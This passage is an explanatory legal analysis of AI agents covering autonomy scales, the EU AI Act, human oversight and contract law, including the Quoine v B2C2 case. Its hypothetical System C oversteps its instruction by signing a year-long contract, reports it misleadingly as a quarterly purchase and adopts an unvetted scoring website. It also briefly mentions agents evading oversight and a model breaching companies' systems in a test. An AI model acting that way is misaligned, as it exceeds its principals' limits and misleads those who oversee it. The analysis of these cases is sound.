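The most damaging objection is that much of what a system does will fit both a short description of its goal and a slightly longer one. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and Rajcic and Søgaard even ask whether legal rights to the cheese would be enough. System C's search for suppliers fits "paper for the quarter for under $3,000" and "paper for the quarter for under $3,000, with no commitments after that" equally well. The two goals would lead to different choices only when a supplier offers a long contract, so testing System C on a hundred ordinary orders would not show which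 one it would follow.

#### Letting the purpose choose the frame

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention usefulness as one possible guide. A legal test already has a use. It is meant to find out whether a person settled the disputed act, and that purpose suggests an answer to each of the four choices:

- The system is all the software between the last human instruction and the act, including the model, its saved notes and its tools.
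- The causes include every person who could have set, changed or stopped the act.
- The goal is the objective the user stated, read together with the deployer's standing instructions.
- Adapting means changing course in a way that no human-written rule prescribed.

Under this frame, System A fails and System C passes, and anyone who dislikes the result can repeat the test. Lawyers are used to working this way. For example, "employee" can cover different people in tax law and employment law because the word serves a different purpose in each.

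People who classify AI agents have also chosen criteria to suit their purposes. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) wanted to document widely used products with real influence, and ended up with 30. They included only products that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, choose their tools, make changes on a computer and cope with vague instructions. They declined to offer a new definition of agency. The threshold of three is somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can check the list against it. The EU AI Act likewise defines "AI system" for its own purposes.

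This answers Abel and colleagues only in part. Legal purposes differ, so the frame that suits a contract claim may not suit a claim about careless design, and the same system could count as an agent in the first but not in the second. Even with a frame chosen, somebody still has to describe the goal and decide how much unspoken meaning to read into "keep us in paper", as courts already do with instructions to human staff. The parties should agree on the frame before anyone runs the test, because afterwards each will argue for the one that helps its case.

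### Step 4: Grade how much the system decides alone

Passing the test doesn't mean that a system acted alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade autonomy and three other properties from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much a system can change with how consequential its surroundings are. Goal complexity rises as a system handles more subgoals and trade-offs between them, while generality depends on the range of tasks it can do. They apply the grades to four systems, all fairly old by now:

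| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but a lower grade for everything else. The car can do fewer kinds of task than the chatbot but has far more effect on the people around it. A single figure for "how agentic" a product is would hide these differences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that new tools or a different deployment can change a system's grades even if the underlying model stays the same.

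On the autonomy scale, a level 3 system does most tasks independently but relies on its principal for critical decisions. A level 4 system can do everything alone in certain circumstances. System C signed a year-long contract without asking, which puts it at least at level 4. System A is at level 1 because it automates only a single task.

Efficacy is harder to grade for software that makes deals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into simulated, physical, and mediated ones, where a system affects the outside world only through people. System C's contract fits none of these well. The studio can't reset it like a simulation, no object moved, and no person carried out the signature. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that later versions of their framework could account for reversibility, which would matter a great deal for contracts and payments.

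#### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, look at the person instead. They measure autonomy by how little an AI agent's design calls on its user, and they name each level after the role left to that user. For the studio's paper, the levels could work like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the purchase and places the order. System C looks up prices on request. |
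| 2 | Collaborator | System C drafts a plan that the user can edit. They share the work, and the user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | System C runs the purchase but asks whether a low price matters more than a short contract. |
| 4 | Approver | System C selects the annual subscription and asks for a yes or no before signing. |
| 5 | Observer | System C signs. The user can read the log or switch everything off. |

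Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because a person answers a question in both. A level 3 consultant is asked about a trade-off before the system decides, while a level 4 approver is asked to approve a choice the system has already made. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers stop paying attention and approve requests automatically. Someone who clicks "allow" 200 times a day is an approver according to the settings but close to an observer in practice.

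The scale assumes that the system is already an agent. System A orders paper for weeks without involving anybody, so the scale would class its user as an observer and place System A at level 5. Feng and colleagues make a related point when they say that software that runs unsupervised in the background with only a calculator as a tool has high autonomy and low agency. A high level on their scale is therefore not evidence that the software chose anything, so the causal test has to be applied first.

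An expert who testifies that a product is "level 3" has to name the scale, because the same number can mean different degrees of autonomy on different scales. Staufer and colleagues treat level 3 autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as equivalent to level 2 on Feng's. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's levels to sort a company's own AI agents by risk. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) has its own five levels for allocating liability and shifts responsibility from the user towards the developer as the level rises.

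Interface models its scheme on British law for automated vehicles, in which the person in the car is not responsible for how the car drives itself. The comparison works less well if the user sets the level of autonomy. If the studio turns off System C's approval requests, it has chosen to give up control, and it isn't obvious why responsibility should move to the developer.

### Permissions, approval settings and logs

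A system's permissions, including its tools, accounts and any spending limits, show the most it could have done. If System C had no tool for accepting terms, it couldn't have signed, however good it was at comparing suppliers. The investigator needs the permissions that applied on the day of the act, since a deployer can change them quickly.

Approval settings show which acts were supposed to wait for a person. For example, users can run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in several ways. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default is to ask before writing any file or running any command. Users can also skip the permission checks entirely, which Anthropic advises against outside isolated environments. Auto mode is between these two: a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, reviews each tool call for potentially destructive actions before it runs.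 An act may therefore be recorded as having passed review even though no person saw it, so the investigator should find out who or what reviewed it.

A single product can operate at several levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues placed ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 on Feng's scale. It needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, reached levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, customers are typically involved in every choice while they build an agent, which puts it at level 1 or 2. The agent then runs at levels 3 to 5 whenever an email arrives or a database changes. In HubSpot's Breeze, actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

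Staufer and colleagues used public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025, and ran no experiments on the products. Their levels describe what the products allowed at that time, and some have surely changed since. They also found that 12 of the 30 products offered users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a limit, so an investigator may find that the user never had a log.

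Where logs exist, evaluators can use them to check what people did with their settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) They had largely stopped approving each step and instead watched and intervened. That doesn't quite match any of Feng's roles, because an observer at level 5 can't steer.

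So the grade should apply to the session in which the act took place and, if possible, to the act itself. Even a good log can be misleading. Anthropic, for example, sees individual tool calls from customers who build their own products on its models, but it may miss a human review that happens later. Its estimate that 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way also relied on Claude to classify them.

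#### Mistaking capability for permission

People often treat evidence of what an AI agent can do as evidence of what somebody let it do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, measured by how long a person would need for the same tasks. Anthropic's logs measure how long Claude itself spent working. The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. Although the two measures differ, Anthropic concludes from them that people give its models less latitude than the models could handle. A lawyer who wants to show that an AI agent acted alone therefore needs more than a benchmark, which shows only that the agent might have been able to.

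The reverse mistake, rating a system as less autonomous than it is, may be more expensive. An AI agent that fails most purchasing tests can still have a company card with no spending limit. Feng and colleagues propose an evaluation that could overlook this. A tester first runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, advice and finally close collaboration until it reaches a pass mark. The help it needed determines its autonomy level. This would identify a system that can't proceed without a person's click, but it would also give a low level to a system too weak to finish alone, even if its owner lets it spend freely.

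Their proposal for "autonomy certificates" is more promising as evidence. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an AI agent can operate with particular tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. The certificate would describe only the set-up that the body examined, so an investigator would have to check whether the set-up in use matches it.

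For System C, the evidence might be an account that could accept terms, a setting that required no approval, and a log with no human message between the objective and the signature. On those facts, the user was an observer of that act. If the log instead records a click on "allow", the user was an approver, and the investigator should find out what was on the screen. If the box read "Paper for the quarter, $2,600", she approved a purchase based on a description that left out the other nine months.

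## What counts as AI under the EU AI Act, and whom the Act makes responsible

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. It has no separate rules for AI agents, so a company that wants to know its duties must first determine whether its software is an "AI system". Software can qualify as one without choosing any of its own steps.

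Article 3(1) defines an AI system, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements:

1. The system runs on machines.
2. Its designers gave it some degree of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It has objectives, which may be explicit or implicit.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
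6. Those outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.
7. The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Most of these elements exclude very little. The Commission, the EU's executive body, treats a program as autonomous enough if it works out a result by itself after a person types in the data. Adaptation is optional because the definition says only that a system "may" adapt. The design studio's System A runs unattended on a computer, has the built-in objective of keeping paper in stock, and makes decisions that send money to a supplier, so whether the Act covers it depends on the fifth element, inference.

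### Inference, not planning

Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, excludes from the definition of AI systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". (A natural person is a human being, not a company.) The recital lists two kinds of techniques that enable inference. In machine learning, software learns from data how to achieve an objective. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, it draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded.

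Even a simple system can perform inference in the Act's sense. To build a spam filter, people label a collection of emails as spam or not spam, and training extracts patterns that the filter then applies to new messages. The Commission gives this filter as an example of an AI system, even though it doesn't plan and can only apply labels.

The Commission excludes software such as a database search for everyone who bought a product last month, a dashboard that charts sales, and a forecast that uses last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's. It also excludes a chess program that scores positions by a formula and has not learned from data, even though the program searches several moves ahead and a spam filter does not.

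| Software | Does it work out a series of steps? | Is it an AI system under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| System A | No | No |
| Chess program with a hand-written scoring formula | Yes | No |
| Trained spam filter | No | Yes |
| System B | No | Yes |
| System C | Yes | Yes |

System A falls outside the Act because a programmer set its stock level, price limit and order size. It would probably stay outside even if it forecast the studio's paper use by averaging past weeks, since the Commission excludes shop sales forecasts made that way. System B meets the Act's definition of AI. A programmer wrote its ordering rule, but a trained language model reads the price that the rule depends on, so the rules don't come "solely" from people. System C meets the definition for the same reason, whether or not it plans.

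The Act therefore separates System A from System B, but finding who chose a disputed action depends on the difference between System B and System C, so proving that a product is an AI system does not prove that it chose anything. Under other laws, the tests differ. The American definition of an "electronic agent" and the EU definition of algorithmic trading can both include a program that only follows fixed rules.

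### The dispute over regression and expert systems

Some older techniques are much harder to classify. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, by weighting several factors. A computer fits the weights to past data. The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission considers these systems able to infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats their many years of use as one sign of this.

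*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish civil-liberties group ICCL, objects that this contradicts the recital, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. ICCL argues that any one of the three should be enough and that the age of a technique should be irrelevant. It also proposes a narrower reading of the exclusion. The Commission distinguishes adjustments that make a system run more efficiently from adjustments to its decision-making model. ICCL considers software that uses logistic regression to decide who receives public benefits to be covered because it makes the second kind of adjustment.

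The law-firm blog Data Protection Report interpreted the same passage as good news for banks and insurers, because it might take many of their credit-scoring and underwriting systems out of the Act entirely. A lender whose system was exempt would avoid the Act's duties and the fines for breaching them, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though they apply rules that human specialists wrote. Data Protection Report traces the contradiction to the recital, which excludes rules written solely by people but includes systems that reason from human knowledge. One could reconcile the two by distinguishing a rule that specifies an operation ("if stock is below 80, buy 160") from knowledge that software combines to reach a conclusion nobody wrote down. But the excluded chess program also arrives at moves nobody wrote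 down, and elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission lists search methods among the techniques that enable inference. The guidelines also mention "non-AI medical device expert systems".

Both criticisms date from the draft of February 2025. The Commission adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025 without answering ICCL's objection or removing the sentences it had quoted. As a possible defence, Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet understand. That would explain why the Commission wanted the exclusion, but the recital contains no exception for old techniques, so ICCL has the better argument on the wording. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter. This dispute doesn't affect Systems B and C, because both contain a language model.

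### What the Commission says about AI agents

The European Commission states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an online answer to companies' questions, that AI agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them. An AI agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, and usually has an interface, which makes the whole an AI system. The Commission calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage".

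Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, agree that an AI agent satisfies every element of the definition. They think the Act deliberately has no special category for agents, because a definition tied to one design would soon need updating. Osmond and Jego object to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", arguing that a system either has a loop of acting and observing or doesn't. They have a point about the loop, but a deployer can still vary how often the system stops for a person's approval, so "levels" is a reasonable word for that.

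The Act defines AI broadly, but the Commission expects companies to have no duties under it for the vast majority of AI systems. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are of two kinds. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Others have an intended use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. As Nannini and colleagues point out, an AI agent that screens CVs is high-risk while one that summarises meetings is not, even if both use the same technology.

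Buying paper isn't on either list. System C's provider (the Act's word for the developer) must still obey the Act's bans, including those on harmful manipulation. Since 2 August 2026, the provider has also had to make sure that people who deal with the system know it is AI, which could matter if System C emails a human sales representative. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission's July 2026 guidelines on this duty include wording specifically about AI agents.

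If the studio then tells System C, "Find us a junior designer. Rank the applicants and book interviews with the best five," the studio moves from the lightest part of the Act to the heaviest, because Annex III covers recruitment.

#### Assessing the whole arrangement

System C might divide the recruitment among three AI agents, one to collect portfolios, one to summarise them and one to rank the candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft expressly applies this to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so the provider could not rely on the argument that only the ranking agent makes a judgment that matters. Software that books a meeting room after somebody has chosen the candidates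 could stay outside the combined system, because it is separable and does not influence the choice.

Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't relabel a system as low-risk simply by requiring somebody to approve its output. Human involvement can, however, help show that the software does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which may qualify for an exemption.

The Commission took comments on the draft guidelines until 23 July 2026, and even the final version won't be binding. But they follow the sensible principle of looking at all the software between the human instruction and the act. Otherwise, dividing a job among enough AI agents could make every part look harmless.

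#### When the high-risk duties begin

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

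The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, confirms both dates and gives one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Because of the delay, a dispute today about a recruitment agent's ranking would have to rely mainly on other law, though the Act's requirements already indicate what a careful company should do.

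### What providers and deployers have to do

A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the system is high-risk, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, and build in logging and human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. The provider must assess the system against these requirements before release, then monitor it in use and report serious incidents.

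The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Someone who uses an AI agent for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign suitable people to oversee the system, watch how it performs, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider.

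These are duties to authorities, who can impose fines for breaches. They don't determine whether a contract that System C signed binds the studio. Compensation for an injured person comes mainly from other law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

#### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or anyone else in the supply chain takes on the provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the seller of System C offered it only for purchasing, the small design studio would become a provider by using it for recruitment, and would need to handle the required risk management and technical documentation. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) warns that organisations can take on these duties without developing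 anything, for example by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose.

The answer changes if the seller advertised System C as an assistant for any office task. Under the Commission's draft, a system presented as broadly useful, without consistent limits on its use, counts as intended for high-risk uses too. The seller would then already be the provider of a high-risk system, and the studio would be only its deployer. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service won't change this if the seller's advertisements show System C ranking job applicants. An investigator should therefore keep the advertisements and user manual along with the logs.

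The EU AI Act regulates a model and the AI agent built on it separately, and each can have its own provider, as Nannini and colleagues explain. A deployer that adds tools and a loop to somebody else's model has built an AI system, so it can be the system's provider while the original developer remains responsible for the model. Osmond and Jego argue that the division between provider and deployer collapses in this case, but the Act is better prepared for it than they suggest. Under separate Commission guidelines, a company that retrains a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Adding a payment tool uses no training compute and so doesn't meet this threshold, although it may increase the system's ability to cause harm far more than retraining would.

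The Act is weaker before a system is released. Many of its duties begin when a provider puts a system on the market or into service, and ordering a company to withdraw a model from sale does little if the model is not yet on sale. In September 2026, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission considers the existing rules adequate, because providers of the most advanced models must manage risks from the start of the main training run until retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the enforcement powers apply to models still in testing.

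### An AI agent that picks its tools while running

Suppose the provider assessed System C for use in recruitment, with access to an applicant database, a calendar, email and a web browser. In its second month, System C finds a website that scores people's "reliability" from their social media posts. It starts using the scores in its rankings and saves a note recommending the site for later jobs, although nobody has changed its code or retrained its model.

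Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. There is a good case for calling this change substantial, because the provider foresaw web browsing but not this website, and nobody has checked the scores for bias. The provider could reply that the system itself is unchanged, and that finding useful sources is what an AI agent is supposed to do.

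Nannini and colleagues call this kind of change in a running system "behavioral drift". They conclude that a high-risk agentic system cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace its drift. Their reasoning is persuasive, because a provider that can't tell how its system has changed can't show that its original assessment still describes the system. No court or regulator has confirmed the conclusion, and it applies only to untraceable drift. If System C's log recorded each website, each saved note and each version of its instructions, an auditor could find the week in which the scores first affected a ranking.

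A log wouldn't be enough to determine who made the modification. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a deployer or other party that modifies a system, but System C isn't a person and can't take on duties. The provider released it with an open web browser, and the studio let it run for weeks without looking at its sources. The original provider seems more likely to be responsible for the change, since the studio altered nothing, but the Act doesn't clearly cover this case. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

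Nannini and colleagues say the provider should first list everything the AI agent can do to the outside world, which systems and data it reaches, and whom it affects. The provider can't finish that list if the agent has an unrestricted browser. It can solve much of the problem by limiting the agent to a fixed set of approved tools and websites, enforced by ordinary software outside the model. System C would still choose among them, but it could use the scoring site only if somebody had approved it. If using the site then became a substantial modification, an investigator could find out who had made that modification.

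### What human oversight requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and resist the tendency to trust it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

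When System C screens job applicants, the overseer needs to see more than the five candidates it recommends. The worst mistake may be ranking a strong applicant 40th, and System C's own summary may leave out the website that led it to rank her there. The overseer should have the full ranking, the applications, and a log of System C's tool calls kept by the surrounding software.

She also needs the power to act on what she sees. She lacks it if her screen has only an "approve" button, or if her manager treats every rejection as a delay, even if the company's written policy gives her the final word.

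She has to decide before the harm occurs. System C might make dozens of tool calls a minute, too many for anyone to follow, and a stop button can't undo rejection letters already sent. The software can instead hold back certain acts, such as sending a rejection or using a new source of information, until she decides. It should do so whatever the model writes, because Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) may lead AI agents to evade oversight.

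#### Recognising nominal approval

Approval is nominal when a person's click is recorded but the person had no real chance to change the result. Suppose an overseer at a large recruitment firm handles 1,200 recommendations a month, and reading each application properly takes four minutes, or 80 hours in total. If the firm gives her only five hours, she has 15 seconds for each application, so her approval will be nominal however carefully she works.

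The log may show that she took a median of six seconds and rejected four of the 1,200 recommendations. A low rejection rate alone proves little, because the system might make few mistakes. But if an audit of a random sample finds that 5% of the recommendations were wrong, she should have rejected about 60, and she caught at most four of them. The firm could also test her by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many she rejects.

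In its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the Commission notes that a recommendation becomes a decision if it is applied automatically. Human review comes close to that when the overseer spends six seconds on each recommendation and approves almost all of them. An investigator who finds this pattern should look beyond the overseer and ask who set her workload, what that person knew about the error rate, and who decided what she would see on the screen.

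## Deciding whether an AI agent's deal binds the person it acted for

None of the duties in the AI Act determines whether the design studio owes its supplier $10,400 for a year's paper. That depends on contract law, which varies from country to country. The rules below come mainly from the United States, from Singapore and other countries whose law grew out of England's, and from a United Nations template. Under most of them, a court would need to answer three questions, in this order:

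1. Did the principal put the software to use for deals of this kind?
2. What could the other side reasonably believe about the deal?
3. Did the other side know, or should it have known, that the deal was a mistake?

If the answer to the first question is no, the deal usually doesn't bind the principal. For example, if a hacker takes over System C and orders paper for another office, the studio didn't put the software to use for that order. If the answer is yes, what the studio privately wanted matters much less than what it let the supplier see.

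### How a human assistant could bind the studio

A human assistant who signed the subscription instead of System C would be a legal agent, so a court would first look at her actual authority, the power her principal gave her. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that this includes implied authority, which covers whatever she reasonably understands the task to require. In their version of the courier example, the principal sets a limit of $100. A legal agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded her authority and must pay the extra $50 herself.

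The studio's instruction was "Keep us in paper for the 13-week quarter for under $3,000." An assistant could reasonably read that as permission to change suppliers. She could not easily read it as permission to commit the studio for a year at more than three times the budget, so she probably had no actual authority to sign.

The contract might still bind the studio through apparent authority, which arises when a principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may act for it. For example, the studio might have given the assistant the title of purchasing manager and paid for everything she had ordered before. The Australian law firm Thomsons notes that internal limits on authority "are irrelevant unless communicated to third parties". This rule is fair to the supplier, because the studio could have told it about the limit and the supplier had no other way to find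 out.

The assistant can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. A message from System C that it "may accept annual terms" shouldn't be enough either. The supplier would have to point to something the studio did, such as connecting System C to the company's purchasing account.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. It can do so in words or by keeping the benefits. Either way, it must know the important facts, and System C reported only "Paper secured for the quarter at $2,600". If the studio used the first delivery relying on that message, it would not ratify the other nine months. If the next invoice shows the 12-month term, and the studio pays it and keeps using the paper, the supplier has a much stronger case for ratification.

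### Why a program is an instrument and not a legal agent

A program can't agree to act under a principal's control, as a legal agent must. Under a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, computer programs therefore count as instruments of the people who use them, and an unforeseen malfunction has the same legal consequences as the failure of any other instrument.

Using an AI agent instead of a human leaves one fewer party who could pay for a loss. If a human who books couriers overspends by $50, the principal can recover the money from her. If she claimed authority she didn't have, the outsider she dealt with can often sue her. System C has no money and can't be sued, so the studio or the supplier bears the whole loss unless one of them has a claim against someone else, such as the developer.

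Taken literally, the instrument view is also harder on principals than agency law, because a pen has no authority to exceed. If System C is like a pen, the studio itself signed for a year, and its instruction about the quarter was a private intention that the supplier never saw. The supplier would not need to rely on apparent authority. In practice the two approaches often give the same answer, because contract law also depends on what the other side could reasonably understand from a party's outward conduct.

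Agency law still governs the people who use the software. If a junior employee started System C without permission, a court would have to decide whether she could bind the studio, just as if she had placed the order by telephone.

### Statutes that bind people to deals nobody reviewed

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for US states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a program or similar tool that somebody uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", wholly or partly without a person's review. Systems A, B and C all fit this definition. An electronic agent is not a legal agent, and the official comment calls it a tool.

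Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person and an electronic agent can form one too. According to the official comment, the intention needed for a contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts the section almost word for word.

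For System A, most of that intention is in the programming, which contains the price limit and the order size. For System C, a court would have to find it mainly in how the studio used the software, giving it an objective and the power to accept terms. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but wrote that artificial intelligence might one day let them act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts could then interpret the definition to match. The Act therefore very probably covers AI agents, though the drafters left judges to work out the legal consequences.

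Section 14 defeats only the argument that there can be no contract because nobody looked at it. Ordinary law still determines the terms and the effect of most mistakes. But section 10 lets a person cancel if she makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, and the program gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. This right doesn't help the studio, because no individual made the error. The drafters call a program's own mistake a "system error" and leave it to the general law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching such errors.

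#### The United Nations template

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws that countries can enact. Its July 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025), expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which may respond differently to the same input. Under article 5, a contract can't fail "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it.

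Article 7 deals with attribution, which means treating software's act as a particular person's. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, it applies. Otherwise the act is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests looking for the person with the strongest link to the act, based on facts such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The studio did all three with System C, although the developer may run the software on its own computers. The studio need not have known about the individual steps.

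The studio may not have to pay even if System C's act is attributed to it. Under article 8, the supplier can't rely on the act if the studio could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the studio didn't expect it. The parties can agree otherwise. Countries can also choose whether to adopt article 8, because some of those who prepared the law thought existing contract rules were enough and feared that a new one would interfere with them.

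The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL laws. Businesses can also write similar rules into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not yet approved as of May.

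UNCITRAL's drafters also considered a rule for determining what a party knew or intended when software acted for it. They omitted the rule, so judges will have to decide this case by case. The most detailed attempt so far comes from Singapore.

### *Quoine v B2C2*: 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of the market-making trades on it. Market makers keep standing offers to buy and sell, which let other customers trade at any time. B2C2 traded there through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

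On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a matching change to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped posting offers, and over the next six days the exchange ran short of them. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

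By then B2C2 was offering the best available price. Boonen had set his program to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each when it found too few offers to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Thirteen trades went through at or just below 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made filled orders irreversible. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one party is wrong about a fundamental term and the other knows it. Singapore law may also give relief if the other party should have known, but only if it also behaved unconscionably. Quoine argued that its two customers had believed they were paying close to the market price, and that Boonen had set his fallback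 to profit from such errors.

#### The search for the programmer's knowledge

Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They held that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and to accept the results, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". The customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, but not about a term of the contracts, because both sides' programs had produced the prices exactly as designed.

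The majority then asked whether B2C2 would have known of a mistake if there had been one. Nobody at the company knew about the trades as they happened. But Boonen's program was deterministic, so the judges could work backwards from what it did to what he had known and wanted. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he programmed the offer, that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They would also have counted anything he learned before the trades.

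The evidence favoured Boonen. He had reduced the fallback price twice, first from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He wanted the program to keep running when offers were scarce, and to protect B2C2 if an unlikely sale went through. Nothing suggested that he had thought about customers with loans. The morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but by then the contracts existed.

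#### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine cancel. He objected that the majority's test required Boonen to know in advance that every sale at his price would result from a mistake. He preferred to ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he found the answer in an email Boonen sent at 6.15 a.m. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords" and that people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious breakdown.

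He would have allowed cancellation only because both sides could see there had been a fundamental error, and because Quoine could reverse the trades without harming anyone who had since relied on them. The majority had rejected a similar test, in which the court imagined the parties meeting on a trading floor, as "wholly artificial". The parties had given up the chance to review each trade before it became binding, and the majority saw no reason to let them do so afterwards.

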